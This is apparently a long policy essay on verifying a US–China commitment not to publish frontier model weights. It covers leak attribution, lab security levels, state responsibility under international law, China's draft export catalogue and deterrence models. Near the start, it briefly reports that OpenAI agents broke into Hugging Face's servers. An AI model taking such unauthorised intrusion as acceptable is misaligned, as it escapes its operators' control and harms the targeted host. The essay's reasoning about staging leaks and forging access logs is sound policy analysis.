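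A site such as Hugging Face records which account uploaded a file, but not necessarily who was using the account. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's own servers in July 2026, an episode mentioned in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Beijing might also not accept Hugging Face's records because the company is American, and Washington might not accept records from China's ModelScope. Intelligence agencies might intercept a message in which a manager approves an upload, but they often refuse to publish such evidence because it would reveal how they got it.

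Logs of a break-in are stronger evidence of a real theft if the laboratory does not control them. To take invented figures, suppose investigators think there is a 30 per cent chance that a laboratory staged a leak, and the laboratory then shows them convincing logs of a break-in. An innocent laboratory would have such logs 60 per cent of the time, since thieves sometimes leave few traces, and a guilty one could forge them 40 per cent of the time. The logs would lower the probability that the leak was staged only to 22 per cent. If a neutral body had kept the logs and a guilty laboratory could fake them only 5 per cent of the time, the probability would fall to about 3 per cent.

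The two governments could move towards the second situation without opening their laboratories. Each laboratory could deposit a cryptographic commitment to its access logs every day, as operators would for their training records. It could not then rewrite an old log after a leak without being caught. It could still make false entries before the day's deposit, but to do that convincingly it would have to plan the upload in advance and keep everyone who ran the storage system quiet.

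### Who gains from a deniable upload?

Companies publish weights because they expect something in return. In October 2026 Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 and promised to release its weights later that month. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* described how Mistral hoped to benefit. The company was selling access to the model through its own service, had trained it with partners in engineering, finance and the public sector, and planned to build specialised models on top of it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also used the launch to argue that Europe can compete in AI. A company that uploaded its weights anonymously would get none of these benefits.

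An unnamed model would also have fewer users, because nobody would have the legal right to use it. After the LLaMA leak, Stanford researchers trained a variant called Alpaca but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* concluded that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright. Large cloud companies would be even more careful. Seven companies sold access to K3 on its first day, and that would not happen with a leaked model.

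This argument is strong against an upload that hides which company made the model. It is weaker against a staged leak, in which the company admits that the model is its own but denies having uploaded it. The company might get credit for a strong model without having released it, as Mistral did with Miqu. Commenters on Hugging Face called that episode a "big PR win" for Mistral, and one called it an excellent marketing opportunity. But a company that staged a leak would look careless to customers who trust it with their data, it would have to keep pretending to fight the leak, and its employees could expose the fraud. Most companies would probably decide that the benefits didn't justify the risks.

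A government's calculation is different because it could benefit from a free model even if the public never learned who trained it. If an American company charges for a model and an equally good one is free, some of its customers will leave. Foreign armies and companies that could not buy access would gain too. CBS News reported that researchers see China's embrace of open-weight models as helping to close the gap with the United States. A government that had to give up open releases under a treaty might look for another way to keep that benefit.

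However, a government would gain less from a disguised upload than from an open release, because banks and software firms avoid models of uncertain legal status. It would also need the laboratory's cooperation. If the upload lost the company money, the government would have to pay or pressure it, and more people would then know that the leak was deliberate. The leading country has the least reason to try, because it would be giving away its advantage.

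A government could also steal a rival's weights and publish them, which would erode the rival's lead and might put the rival in breach of the agreement. But a spy agency that obtained the best American model would usually gain more by letting its own side use it secretly, because publication would give the model to every other country and alert the victim to the theft. Publication is more plausible when the agreement itself is at stake, for example if the government that stole the weights wants an excuse to leave.

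### How well laboratories protect weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways attackers might obtain weights. It defines five levels of security, each by the strongest kind of attack that level should probably stop. The table gives the report's examples of the resources behind each kind of attack.

| Level | Attack that the defences should probably stop | Example of the attacker's resources |
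|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional's opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | An operation by a criminal gang or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

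Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that doing so would take years and require help from governments.

These levels also show which excuses are credible. A laboratory at level 2 can plausibly blame criminals, a dishonest employee or a foreign state, but one at level 4 can plausibly blame only a major state making an exceptional effort. The accused government would then be claiming that one of a handful of countries stole the weights, and those countries would have their own evidence to offer.

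Companies have improved their defences since 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its strongest model at that time, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, for example, a file the size of K3's would take about two weeks to transfer, and the company might notice in that time. Such a limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a copy out of the building. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reported that Google makes engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside computers and phones are forbidden, and that its security chief expected the company's open working environments to become "more constrained".

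Outsiders cannot easily tell what level any company has reached on RAND's scale. No independent rating of the leading American and Chinese laboratories appears to be public, and an accurate one would help thieves. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and say that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. Zhang lists protecting weights against theft among the measures that developers may take.

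Poor security makes a government's denial of a deliberate upload more plausible. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone steals and publishes a poorly defended laboratory's weights, and a 1 per cent chance that its government arranges a deniable upload. If the weights appear online and these are the only two explanations, the probability that the government did it is about 9 per cent. If better defences cut the chance of theft to 0.5 per cent, that probability rises to about 67 per cent, even though the government is no more likely to arrange an upload than before.

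A government that planned to cheat would therefore have a reason to leave its laboratories badly protected. An honest government that paid for good security would suffer fewer leaks, but each leak would look more suspicious to the other side.

### Making poor security a breach in itself

The two governments could deal with this by adding a security standard to the release commitment. Each would promise that its laboratories protected models above the threshold to an agreed level, and inspectors would check the protections regularly. After a leak, investigators would check whether the laboratory had met the standard, using facts such as who had access to the weights, whether the logs were complete and whether one person could copy the file alone. If the laboratory had not met the standard, its government would have broken its promise, and investigators would not have to establish whether anyone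 intended the release.

The standard also removes an incentive to neglect security, because a government could not use weak security as an excuse. Inspectors would also find some failures before a leak. An inspector who found 2,000 employees with unrestricted access to the weights could demand a change while the weights were still secret.

Adding a security standard would make a release commitment harder to verify. The other side could still see a release on the public internet, but it would need access to laboratories to check the standard, as it would to check a training limit. Security inspections are especially awkward because a list of a laboratory's defences would also help someone get past them. The United States would be showing that list to the country it most suspects of wanting to steal the weights, and China would have the same concern about American inspectors. An auditor trusted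 by both governments could keep the details private and report only whether a laboratory had passed, but the two governments would have to find one.

A passing grade would not prove innocence either. A well-protected laboratory could still lose its weights to a determined state. The controls are designed to stop people from acting without permission, so if two people must approve every copy of the weights and managers tell both to approve one, the laboratory has followed the rule. Inspectors could still establish that a copy was made and who approved it, and question those people, which is more than they could do at a laboratory with no such rule.

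A rule on sharing weights may be both the simplest and the most useful part of a standard. LLaMA and Miqu both leaked after their developers had given complete copies to outsiders. The agreement could forbid laboratories to share weights above the threshold, or require them to register every recipient. Inspectors could then check the list of copies without learning much about the laboratory's defences. A laboratory could not blame a leak on a customer if sharing was banned, and would have to name a registered customer if it was allowed.

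## When is a government responsible for what its labs publish?

If investigators prove that a manager at a private laboratory uploaded a forbidden model, they still have not shown that a state broke its promise, because international law does not normally treat a company's conduct as its government's. The other side would have to show how far the government was involved, unless the treaty's wording makes that irrelevant.

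### From forbidding to ordering

Jason Healey, an American researcher on cyber conflict, addressed the same problem with hackers. In *The Spectrum of National Responsibility for Cyberattacks* (2011), he argued that investigators spent too much effort tracing attacks to particular machines and people, when leaders mainly needed to know which government to blame. He arranged governments' possible roles on a ten-step scale. The table applies this scale to a forbidden upload and adds whether international law would treat the upload as the state's own act, under rules explained below.

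| Healey's category | What it would mean for an upload | The state's own act? |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | The government forbids uploads and helps to stop them | No |
| State-prohibited but inadequate | The government tries to stop them but can't | No |
| State-ignored | The government knows and does nothing | No |
| State-encouraged | The lab decides, and official policy favours it | No |
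| State-shaped | The lab decides, with some government support | Usually not |
| State-coordinated | Officials suggest details, such as the timing | Depends on their control |
| State-ordered | Officials tell the lab to upload | Yes |
| State-rogue-conducted | Officials upload without permission | Yes, if they act as officials |
| State-executed | A government agency uploads | Yes |
| State-integrated | An agency and a lab do it together | Yes |

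A state-tolerated lab belongs in the third or fourth row. Open releases by Chinese companies in 2026 are closest to the fourth, since Xi Jinping called in July for countries to encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing certainly could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and concludes that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. This is good evidence that the government tolerated the releases, but not that it ordered any of them.

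### What makes a private act the state's

The rules behind the table's last column are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed them in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them. A state is responsible when some conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Five Articles cover most of the ways in which an upload could be attributable:

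- Article 4 covers the conduct of government bodies, including armies and intelligence agencies.
- Article 5 covers companies to which the law has given some governmental authority, when they use it.
- Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders.
- Article 8 covers private people who act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers private conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

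Article 8 is the most important for laboratories, and its test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States had paid, trained and equipped. The Court held that this support, even with a part in choosing targets, did not make the abuses acts of the United States. The United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. In 1999 an international criminal tribunal used a looser test for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the Court declined to adopt it for state responsibility.

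Giving a laboratory subsidies, cheap electricity and scarce chips would not by itself make a government responsible for a particular upload. Owning the laboratory would not be enough either, because a state-owned company's acts are not automatically the state's, according to the International Law Commission's commentary. The other side would need evidence that the government instructed the laboratory to publish, such as an intercepted message.

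A government can also become responsible for a private act by adopting it afterwards. The International Court of Justice did not treat the Iranian students' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 as Iran's act. But Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, and the Court held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone is not enough, so Beijing would probably not become responsible for a leaked model by congratulating the laboratory, though an official decision to host the file and keep it online might make it responsible.

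### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also be responsible for failing to act. Under the duty of due diligence, it must take reasonable measures to stop people on its territory from seriously harming other states' rights. Failing to do so is the state's own conduct, so it can be responsible even when the private act is not attributable to it.

In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the channel closely, must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The judges also accepted that a state may have to rely on indirect evidence when the facts lie inside another country's borders, which would help a government trying to prove what happened inside a foreign laboratory.

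A state can bear one kind of responsibility without the other. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court found that Serbia had not committed the killings at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to prevent them, because it had influence over the killers and did not use it.

How much a government must do depends on what it knew, what it could have done and how serious the danger was. It does not have to prevent every release, so a government that licensed its labs, inspected them and investigated suspicious transfers could have met its duty even if a model's weights leaked.

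Without a treaty, the duty of due diligence would not help much against open releases. No general rule of international law forbids publishing a model, so an injured state would have to identify serious harm to its own rights and link that harm to the release. Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, listed it among voluntary norms.

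The duty suits a training limit better than a ban on releasing weights. A government that receives a warning during a forbidden run can still stop it, and if it does nothing, the other side can point to the date of the warning. A warning about an upload usually comes when the weights are already public, so the two governments would argue about what should have happened earlier.

### Promising a result

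The wording of a release commitment decides how much of this anyone has to prove. Compare three versions:

1. *The government will not publish covered weights.* The accuser has to show that the upload was the state's own act.
2. *The government will take reasonable measures to prevent publication.* The accuser has to show that the government did too little.
3. *No covered weights will be published from the country's territory.* The accuser has to show only that it happened.

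The third version makes the government responsible whether a minister, a manager, an angry employee or a thief uploaded the file. This removes most of the argument about whether a private act counts as the state's breach. In the first section's invented example, a release commitment had a 60 per cent chance of producing a firm judgement on that question and a 43 per cent chance overall. Raising the first figure to 95 per cent would raise the overall chance to 68 per cent.

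A promise that forbids publishing weights from a country's territory is poorly worded, because an employee or a thief can upload the file from another country. Investigators would have to find out where the uploader was, which can be as hard as finding the uploader. A better version would forbid the publication of covered weights that were trained in the country or by its companies. Investigators would then only have to trace the model, and they have tests for that if the lab has supplied a reference to compare it with.

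The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent for this kind of promise. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. Under the compromise in Article VI, states must authorise and continually supervise their companies' activities in space and bear international responsibility for them as they do for their own, so a company's breach of the treaty's rules is also a breach by its government.

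In 2018, Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, had four tiny satellites launched on an Indian rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission, partly because it doubted that others could track them. The United States was still responsible for the satellites under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. But it had a licensing system, so it could show that the launch was unauthorised and punish the company, which paid $900,000 to settle the case.

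### Would governments accept blame for thefts?

Governments have better reasons to refuse this responsibility for weights than for rockets, because spies and criminals steal files but do not steal and launch rockets. The most likely state thief may also be the other party to the treaty, which could then accuse the victim of a breach. General law offers little protection. Article 23 of the 2001 Articles excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance impossible, but not when the state has assumed the risk. A court could find that theft was foreseeable and that a government which promised the result had accepted the risk.

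The objection is strong if a treaty attaches the same consequences to every publication, but weaker if the treaty presumes that the government is responsible and allows it to prove otherwise. The government could do so by showing that its laboratory met the agreed security standard, that it reported the theft promptly and that it let a neutral body examine the access logs. Similarly, under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state that sponsors a deep-sea mining company is not liable for damage the company causes by breaking the rules if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures to make it comply.

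Such a presumption puts the burden of proof on the government that can get the evidence. Washington would ordinarily have to prove what had happened inside a Chinese laboratory, but under the presumption Beijing would have to produce the logs or accept the finding. But a government could then avoid blame for a theft only by letting outsiders inspect the laboratory.

A government could hardly blame theft for a breach of a training limit, since a large run needs a building full of chips for weeks or months. It might plausibly say that a foreign tenant had misused rented chips, but it could have required the building's owner to check how they were being used.

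### China's draft export rules

A government that promised a result would need a law to make its laboratories comply. On 16 October 2026, China proposed much of such a law, though for a different purpose. Its commerce and science ministries issued a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI entries would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

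According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, the banned technologies include AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, if it passes certain performance thresholds. Technologies that need a licence include AI tools for finding software flaws, some chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

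Model weights are in the licensed group. The entry covers a large model's "core technology", which ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, lists as the weights, key saved copies, source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model is covered if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion weights.
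- It ranks in the global top ten, in public evaluations by leading testing organisations or large industry platforms, on overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure.

No Chinese model meets the computation threshold yet. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models since mid-2024, including K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, have at least two trillion weights, but a laboratory could avoid the size condition by making its next model slightly smaller. The ranking condition is harder to avoid but vaguer, because testing organisations disagree and a model could qualify on one narrow list. Because rankings move with the technology, officials would not have to raise that condition every year.

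#### One condition or two?

Reports differ on how these conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report from the day of the announcement, described controls on models that were trained on "important data" and also had two trillion weights or a top-ten rank. "Important data" is a Chinese legal category for information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, described models trained on such data and models above the thresholds as separate groups.

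The body of the ministry's announcement doesn't settle the matter, because the conditions are in an annex. But Akin, ChinaTalk and Jincheng Tongda & Neal all treat the three thresholds as alternatives. Akin lists models trained on important data as a separate entry, not as a further condition on models above the thresholds. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also discuss the two separately and give the exceptions to the important-data entry. One applies when important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material and the company meets several other conditions. The Bloomberg version was probably a summary that merged two entries.

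If the thresholds are alternatives, an outsider can verify that K3 is covered by counting its 2.8 trillion weights. On Bloomberg's reading, the outsider would also have to know what Moonshot trained it on, which only the company knows.

#### Open releases

The draft is much less strict about public releases than private transfers. The ministry told reporters that the main test was whether restricted technology moved from inside China to another country, according to answers reprinted in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* on IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. The table shows how the draft would treat a model above the thresholds.

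| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, because the weights are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's computers | Licence |
| Installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |

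Under an automatic licence, the government approves an export almost as soon as the company files the papers. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* described it as letting exports proceed upon registration. Shivam cites an analyst, Alex Colville, who thought the practical effect was still unclear.

Under the draft, a company could publish its best weights to the whole world more easily than it could send them to one foreign customer, which is nearly the opposite of a release commitment. But Beijing could adapt the draft to implement a release commitment in domestic law by ending automatic licences for covered models and refusing ordinary ones. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is partly trying to show the world that it can cut off the supply.

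Beijing would also have to extend the ministry's test to models that Chinese companies train abroad, because their weights might never have been inside China.

#### The register already in force

Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, even though the catalogue was only a proposal. The requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect and covers exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses its use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. The company must state the recipient, the country, and the technology's purpose and expected price.

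None of these cases mentions publishing weights, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing a model's weights as an example of the second, and most open releases come with a licence that anyone abroad may accept. ChinaTalk noticed that the form asks about exports made without a contract, a question that may also be aimed at open releases. At least two companies seem to have read the rule as covering open releases. On 23 October, IT之家 quoted a social media account of the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

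Control of a company can also bring a technology under the rule. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and a Chinese security review later led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk thinks a similar deal would now need an export licence. If Beijing claims this much control over companies that have moved abroad, it will be less convincing when it says it could not control a company still in China.

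The consultation ended on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the amendment as proposed. But it also describes the consultation as still running, so it may have been written weeks before it was posted. Akin's article of 20 November has the same problem.

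### What a licence does to deniability

Suppose China adopts the catalogue, removes the automatic licence for open releases, and promises the United States that no covered weights will be published. In 2027 a Chinese model with three trillion weights appears under an unfamiliar name. Washington can ask whether the Commerce Ministry licensed the release. If it did, the government authorised the release and can't blame anyone else. If it didn't, someone committed an offence under Chinese law, and Washington can ask Beijing to investigate and prosecute.

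Without such a law, Beijing could truthfully say that a private company had done something legal. If the law existed, Beijing's response to a release would show where it belongs on Healey's scale. A government that questions the laboratory's managers, hands over the logs and prosecutes the uploader is in the first or second row. One that does nothing for six months is in the third, and has probably also failed in its duty of due diligence.

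The same request would be useful after a real theft, because an honest government would want to find the thief anyway.

A government that wanted a deniable upload could still stage both the leak and the prosecution, but it would need a defendant, who might reveal the scheme. It could also let the investigation run out of time without finding anyone, as honest investigations sometimes do. A licensing rule therefore makes a deniable upload harder but doesn't rule it out.

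Several details would weaken the rule as it stands:

- Exporters decide for themselves whether a technology is covered, according to the ministry's answers as IT之家 reprinted them. A laboratory could claim that it had misjudged a top-ten ranking.
- Technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open source is outside the controls. If that included weights published without a licence, a company could escape the rule by breaking it. Beijing would have to exclude unlicensed releases explicitly.
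- China's regulations on technology trade, as first issued in 2001, provided for criminal charges in serious cases and otherwise for fines of up to five times the illegal gains. An anonymous free upload earns nothing, so only the criminal charge would frighten anyone.
- The register belongs to Beijing. Washington would not know whether an entry existed, or when someone had made it, unless the treaty gave it access.

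### How Chinese releases changed

Chinese laboratories were releasing their models more cautiously by the middle of November. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot had done the same with K3.1 Pro.

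Ding and Anderson reasonably connect these changes to the October proposal. The draft would ban exports of AI that can write certain kinds of malicious code, and automatic licences are for technologies on the licensed list, not the banned one. A company that wanted to publish a very capable model would therefore have good reason to make it worse at hacking.

But there were other causes too. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba sells cloud services, so it may have kept its flagship model closed to earn more from it. Three or four releases over a few weeks are too few to tell these explanations apart.

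The draft may also have had the opposite effect for a time. ChinaTalk pointed out that weights published before the final rules would fall outside them, which gave laboratories a reason to hurry. The quick registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax are consistent with this, though the releases may simply have been due. In any case, Alibaba said in September that it planned larger models, with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

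If the caution lasts, Beijing will find a release commitment easier to accept, because it would forbid less that Chinese companies still want to do. Compliance would also be harder to judge, because a laboratory that closes its models for commercial reasons looks the same from outside as one whose government is keeping a promise.

### American controls

The American government acted more abruptly in 2026, but on access to models rather than the release of weights. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to its new Fable 5 model, Shivam reported. A Shenzhen city government trade bulletin of 22 June described the measure as a ban on foreign entities using two AI models. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the Trump administration, says that export controls on Anthropic's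 Mythos and Fable kept them off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department had revoked the Anthropic order by 6 July, according to a later issue of the Shenzhen bulletin.

Anthropic had not published the weights of either model, so the American order had no need to address their movement. It restricted who could use the models through the company's servers. China's draft covers the movement of weights and leaves that kind of access free. But the order shows that Washington can restrict a company's model at short notice, which weakens any future claim that the US government can't control its laboratories.

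The United States treats Chinese open models more leniently than American closed ones, according to the Center for American Progress. An executive order of 2 June set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models, which the think tank calls a secret licensing system in practice. The administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but exempted them from the framework after American technology companies objected. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot check the terms of the exemption. Several groups have sued to obtain the framework.

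Chinese officials have noticed the difference between what Washington asks of China and what it asks of its own companies. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV argued in a post that the United States should investigate companies such as Anthropic and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict model releases.

The United States would need a new rule to match a licensing system like China's. Its closest equivalent was a January 2025 export control on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in the Chinese draft. That control exempted published weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. American export law generally does not cover published information, so a company such as Meta could publish a model above an agreed threshold without committing an offence, and China would have no grounds to ask the United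 States to prosecute.

A US law against publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export controls that stopped him from publishing encryption software. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the controls violated his right to free speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened the controls before the court could rule. No court has decided whether a file of model weights is speech. If one ruled that it is, a treaty could require the United States to prevent publication that its constitution protects.

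## Does catching a breach help once the weights are public?

If investigators trace a forbidden model to a laboratory and establish that its government broke a promise, the other side can only impose a penalty, because the weights are still on the internet. By contrast, inspectors who find a forbidden training run may be able to stop it before the model exists.

### Nobody can recall the copies

Hosting sites can delete a file but not the copies people have already downloaded. If 1,000 people have the weights and a government somehow gets 99 per cent of them to erase theirs, ten copies remain, and any of those ten people can put the file back online. The developer also can't fix downloaded copies if testers later find a new danger.

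Spotting a release quickly still has some value. Software companies can rush to fix the kinds of flaws the model is good at finding, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. Few individuals own hardware that could run a model as large as K3, so those refusals might slow its spread. But governments and companies could take these steps whether or not anyone had promised to withhold the weights.

A finished training run is also hard to undo. If inspectors discover it a month too late, the government can promise to delete the weights, but nobody can confirm that it kept no copy on a portable drive. The damage is smaller than after a public release in one respect, because only one country has the model.

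### Timely warning

Nuclear inspectors have long worked on the principle that detection must leave time to act. Under a 1978 American law on nuclear exports, "timely warning" means that the United States should learn of a diversion well before the other country could turn the material into a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could quickly make a weapon from either. The goal is three months for plutonium still in spent fuel and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

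To stop a run that breaks a training limit before it finishes, the wait until the next inspection, the investigation and the shutdown must together take less time than the run. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days, take 30 days to investigate something suspicious and need another 60 days to have the chips switched off. In the worst case, they stop a run 180 days after it began. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 289 days on 10,000 H100 chips, so they would stop it with more than three months left. A site with more than about 16,000 chips could finish the run before inspectors stopped it, so the largest sites would need permanent inspectors or instruments.

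Someone must also be able to stop the training run. If a company is training in secret, its own government can cut off the power. If the government ordered the run, the other side can only make threats, but it can make them while the cheating government still has something to gain by stopping.

A release leaves no such interval, because uploading a file the size of K3 takes hours and no practical inspection schedule is that frequent. A useful warning would have to come before the upload.

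### When does cheating pay?

If a warning can't arrive in time, detection can still help by deterring governments from cheating. In the simplest calculation, cheating pays if

gain > (chance of detection) × (chance of attribution) × (penalty).

Attribution here includes tracing the file or the run, ruling out a leak and showing that the state is to blame. The penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain, is 1 divided by the product of the two chances. The figures in the table are illustrative.

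| Promise | Detection | Attribution | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release commitment | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.0 times the gain |
| Release commitment, attribution harder | 0.99 | 0.20 | 5.1 times |
| Training limit | 0.40 | 0.95 | 2.6 times |
| Training limit, half of detected runs stopped in time | 0.40 | 0.95 | 2.1 times |

In the first comparison, the release commitment needs the smaller penalty because inspectors miss 60 per cent of forbidden training runs. If the chance of attributing a release falls below about 38 per cent, the training limit needs the smaller penalty instead. Better monitoring of the internet would hardly help, since raising the chance of detecting a release from 0.99 to 1 lowers the required penalty only from 5.1 to 5.0.

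The last row adds timely warning to the calculation. If inspectors stop half of the runs they detect, the cheat loses the gain in 20 per cent of attempts and also risks the penalty.

The gains from breaking the two promises also differ, because a country that secretly trains a stronger model has it to itself, while one that uploads a model gives it to everyone, including its rival. If a secret run were worth ten times as much to the country as an upload, a training limit would need a penalty of about 26 units to deter cheating, compared with 5.1 for a release commitment when attribution is poor. Releases could therefore be easier to deter than secret training, even if they are harder to attribute.

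The value of catching a breach also depends on the penalty. If one side breaks a training limit, the other can resume training to try to restore the balance. But if one side publishes a dangerous model, publishing another in return would only add to the harm, so the penalty would have to come from somewhere else, such as trade. The September summit also produced a $30 billion reciprocal tariff-reduction arrangement, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and either government could threaten to suspend something of that kind. Chip export controls are another possibility, but MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep them out of the AI talks.

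The calculation also assumes that the injured government will impose the penalty. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out" breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If Washington punished only half the breaches it could prove, every multiple in the table would double. The history of the 1987 missile treaty gives the paper's complaint some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019.

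### Punishing the wrong party

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, developed a fuller model of the problem. They had hacking in mind, but the structure fits anonymous uploads:

1. One of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to take it.
2. The defender sees a signal. It may point to the right attacker, to the wrong one or to nobody, and it may appear when there was no attack.
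3. The defender works out how likely each attacker is to be guilty, and retaliates against anyone above a certain probability.

How sure the defender needs to be depends on how much it gains from retaliating and how much it loses by making a mistake. If it gains 0.25 from retaliating and loses an extra 1 when it hits an innocent party, it needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. In the earlier example of leaked weights, the probability that the government had staged the leak was 9 per cent for a poorly defended laboratory and 67 per cent for a well-defended one, so this defender would not retaliate in either case.

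Baliga and colleagues' main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more often too, because the defender suspects the aggressive one more after every attack and the others less. They give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics, when, according to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. Similarly, if Washington came to assume that Beijing was behind every anonymously released model, a third country or a criminal group could publish stolen weights with less fear of being blamed. A treaty between only Washington and Beijing would not cover that country or group.

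Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence in the model, but not always. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and at first it misses a third of the Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect all of them, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure enough to punish what looks like a Saudi attack, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes the signals pointing to Israel less reliable too, and in the end Iran punishes nobody. The chance that Israel attacks when it has the opportunity rises from 80 to 100 per cent, and Saudi Arabia's from 50 to 100.

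In another example, American investigators learn to recognise code that only North Korean hackers use, though they find it in only some of the attacks. When the code is missing, they now think a false alarm is more likely and retaliate less often, so the chance of an attack rises from 25 to 33 per cent. A registry of models' fingerprints could have a similar effect. If investigators expected every Chinese model to match a registered fingerprint, they might treat an unmatched file as innocent, which would benefit a laboratory that had registered a false fingerprint.

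These results support spending more effort on detecting forbidden training. Baliga and colleagues show that detecting more attacks always helps if the new evidence never leads the defender to punish the wrong party. A forbidden training run in a known building nearly meets this condition, because investigators can start with the owner. Investigators already detect nearly all releases, so any improvement there must come from better attribution.

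A government wrongly punished over a leaked model might leave the treaty, and it would then be free to publish any weights it liked. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, investigators at first wrongly blamed Iraq for intrusions into the American defence department's computer networks. The government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

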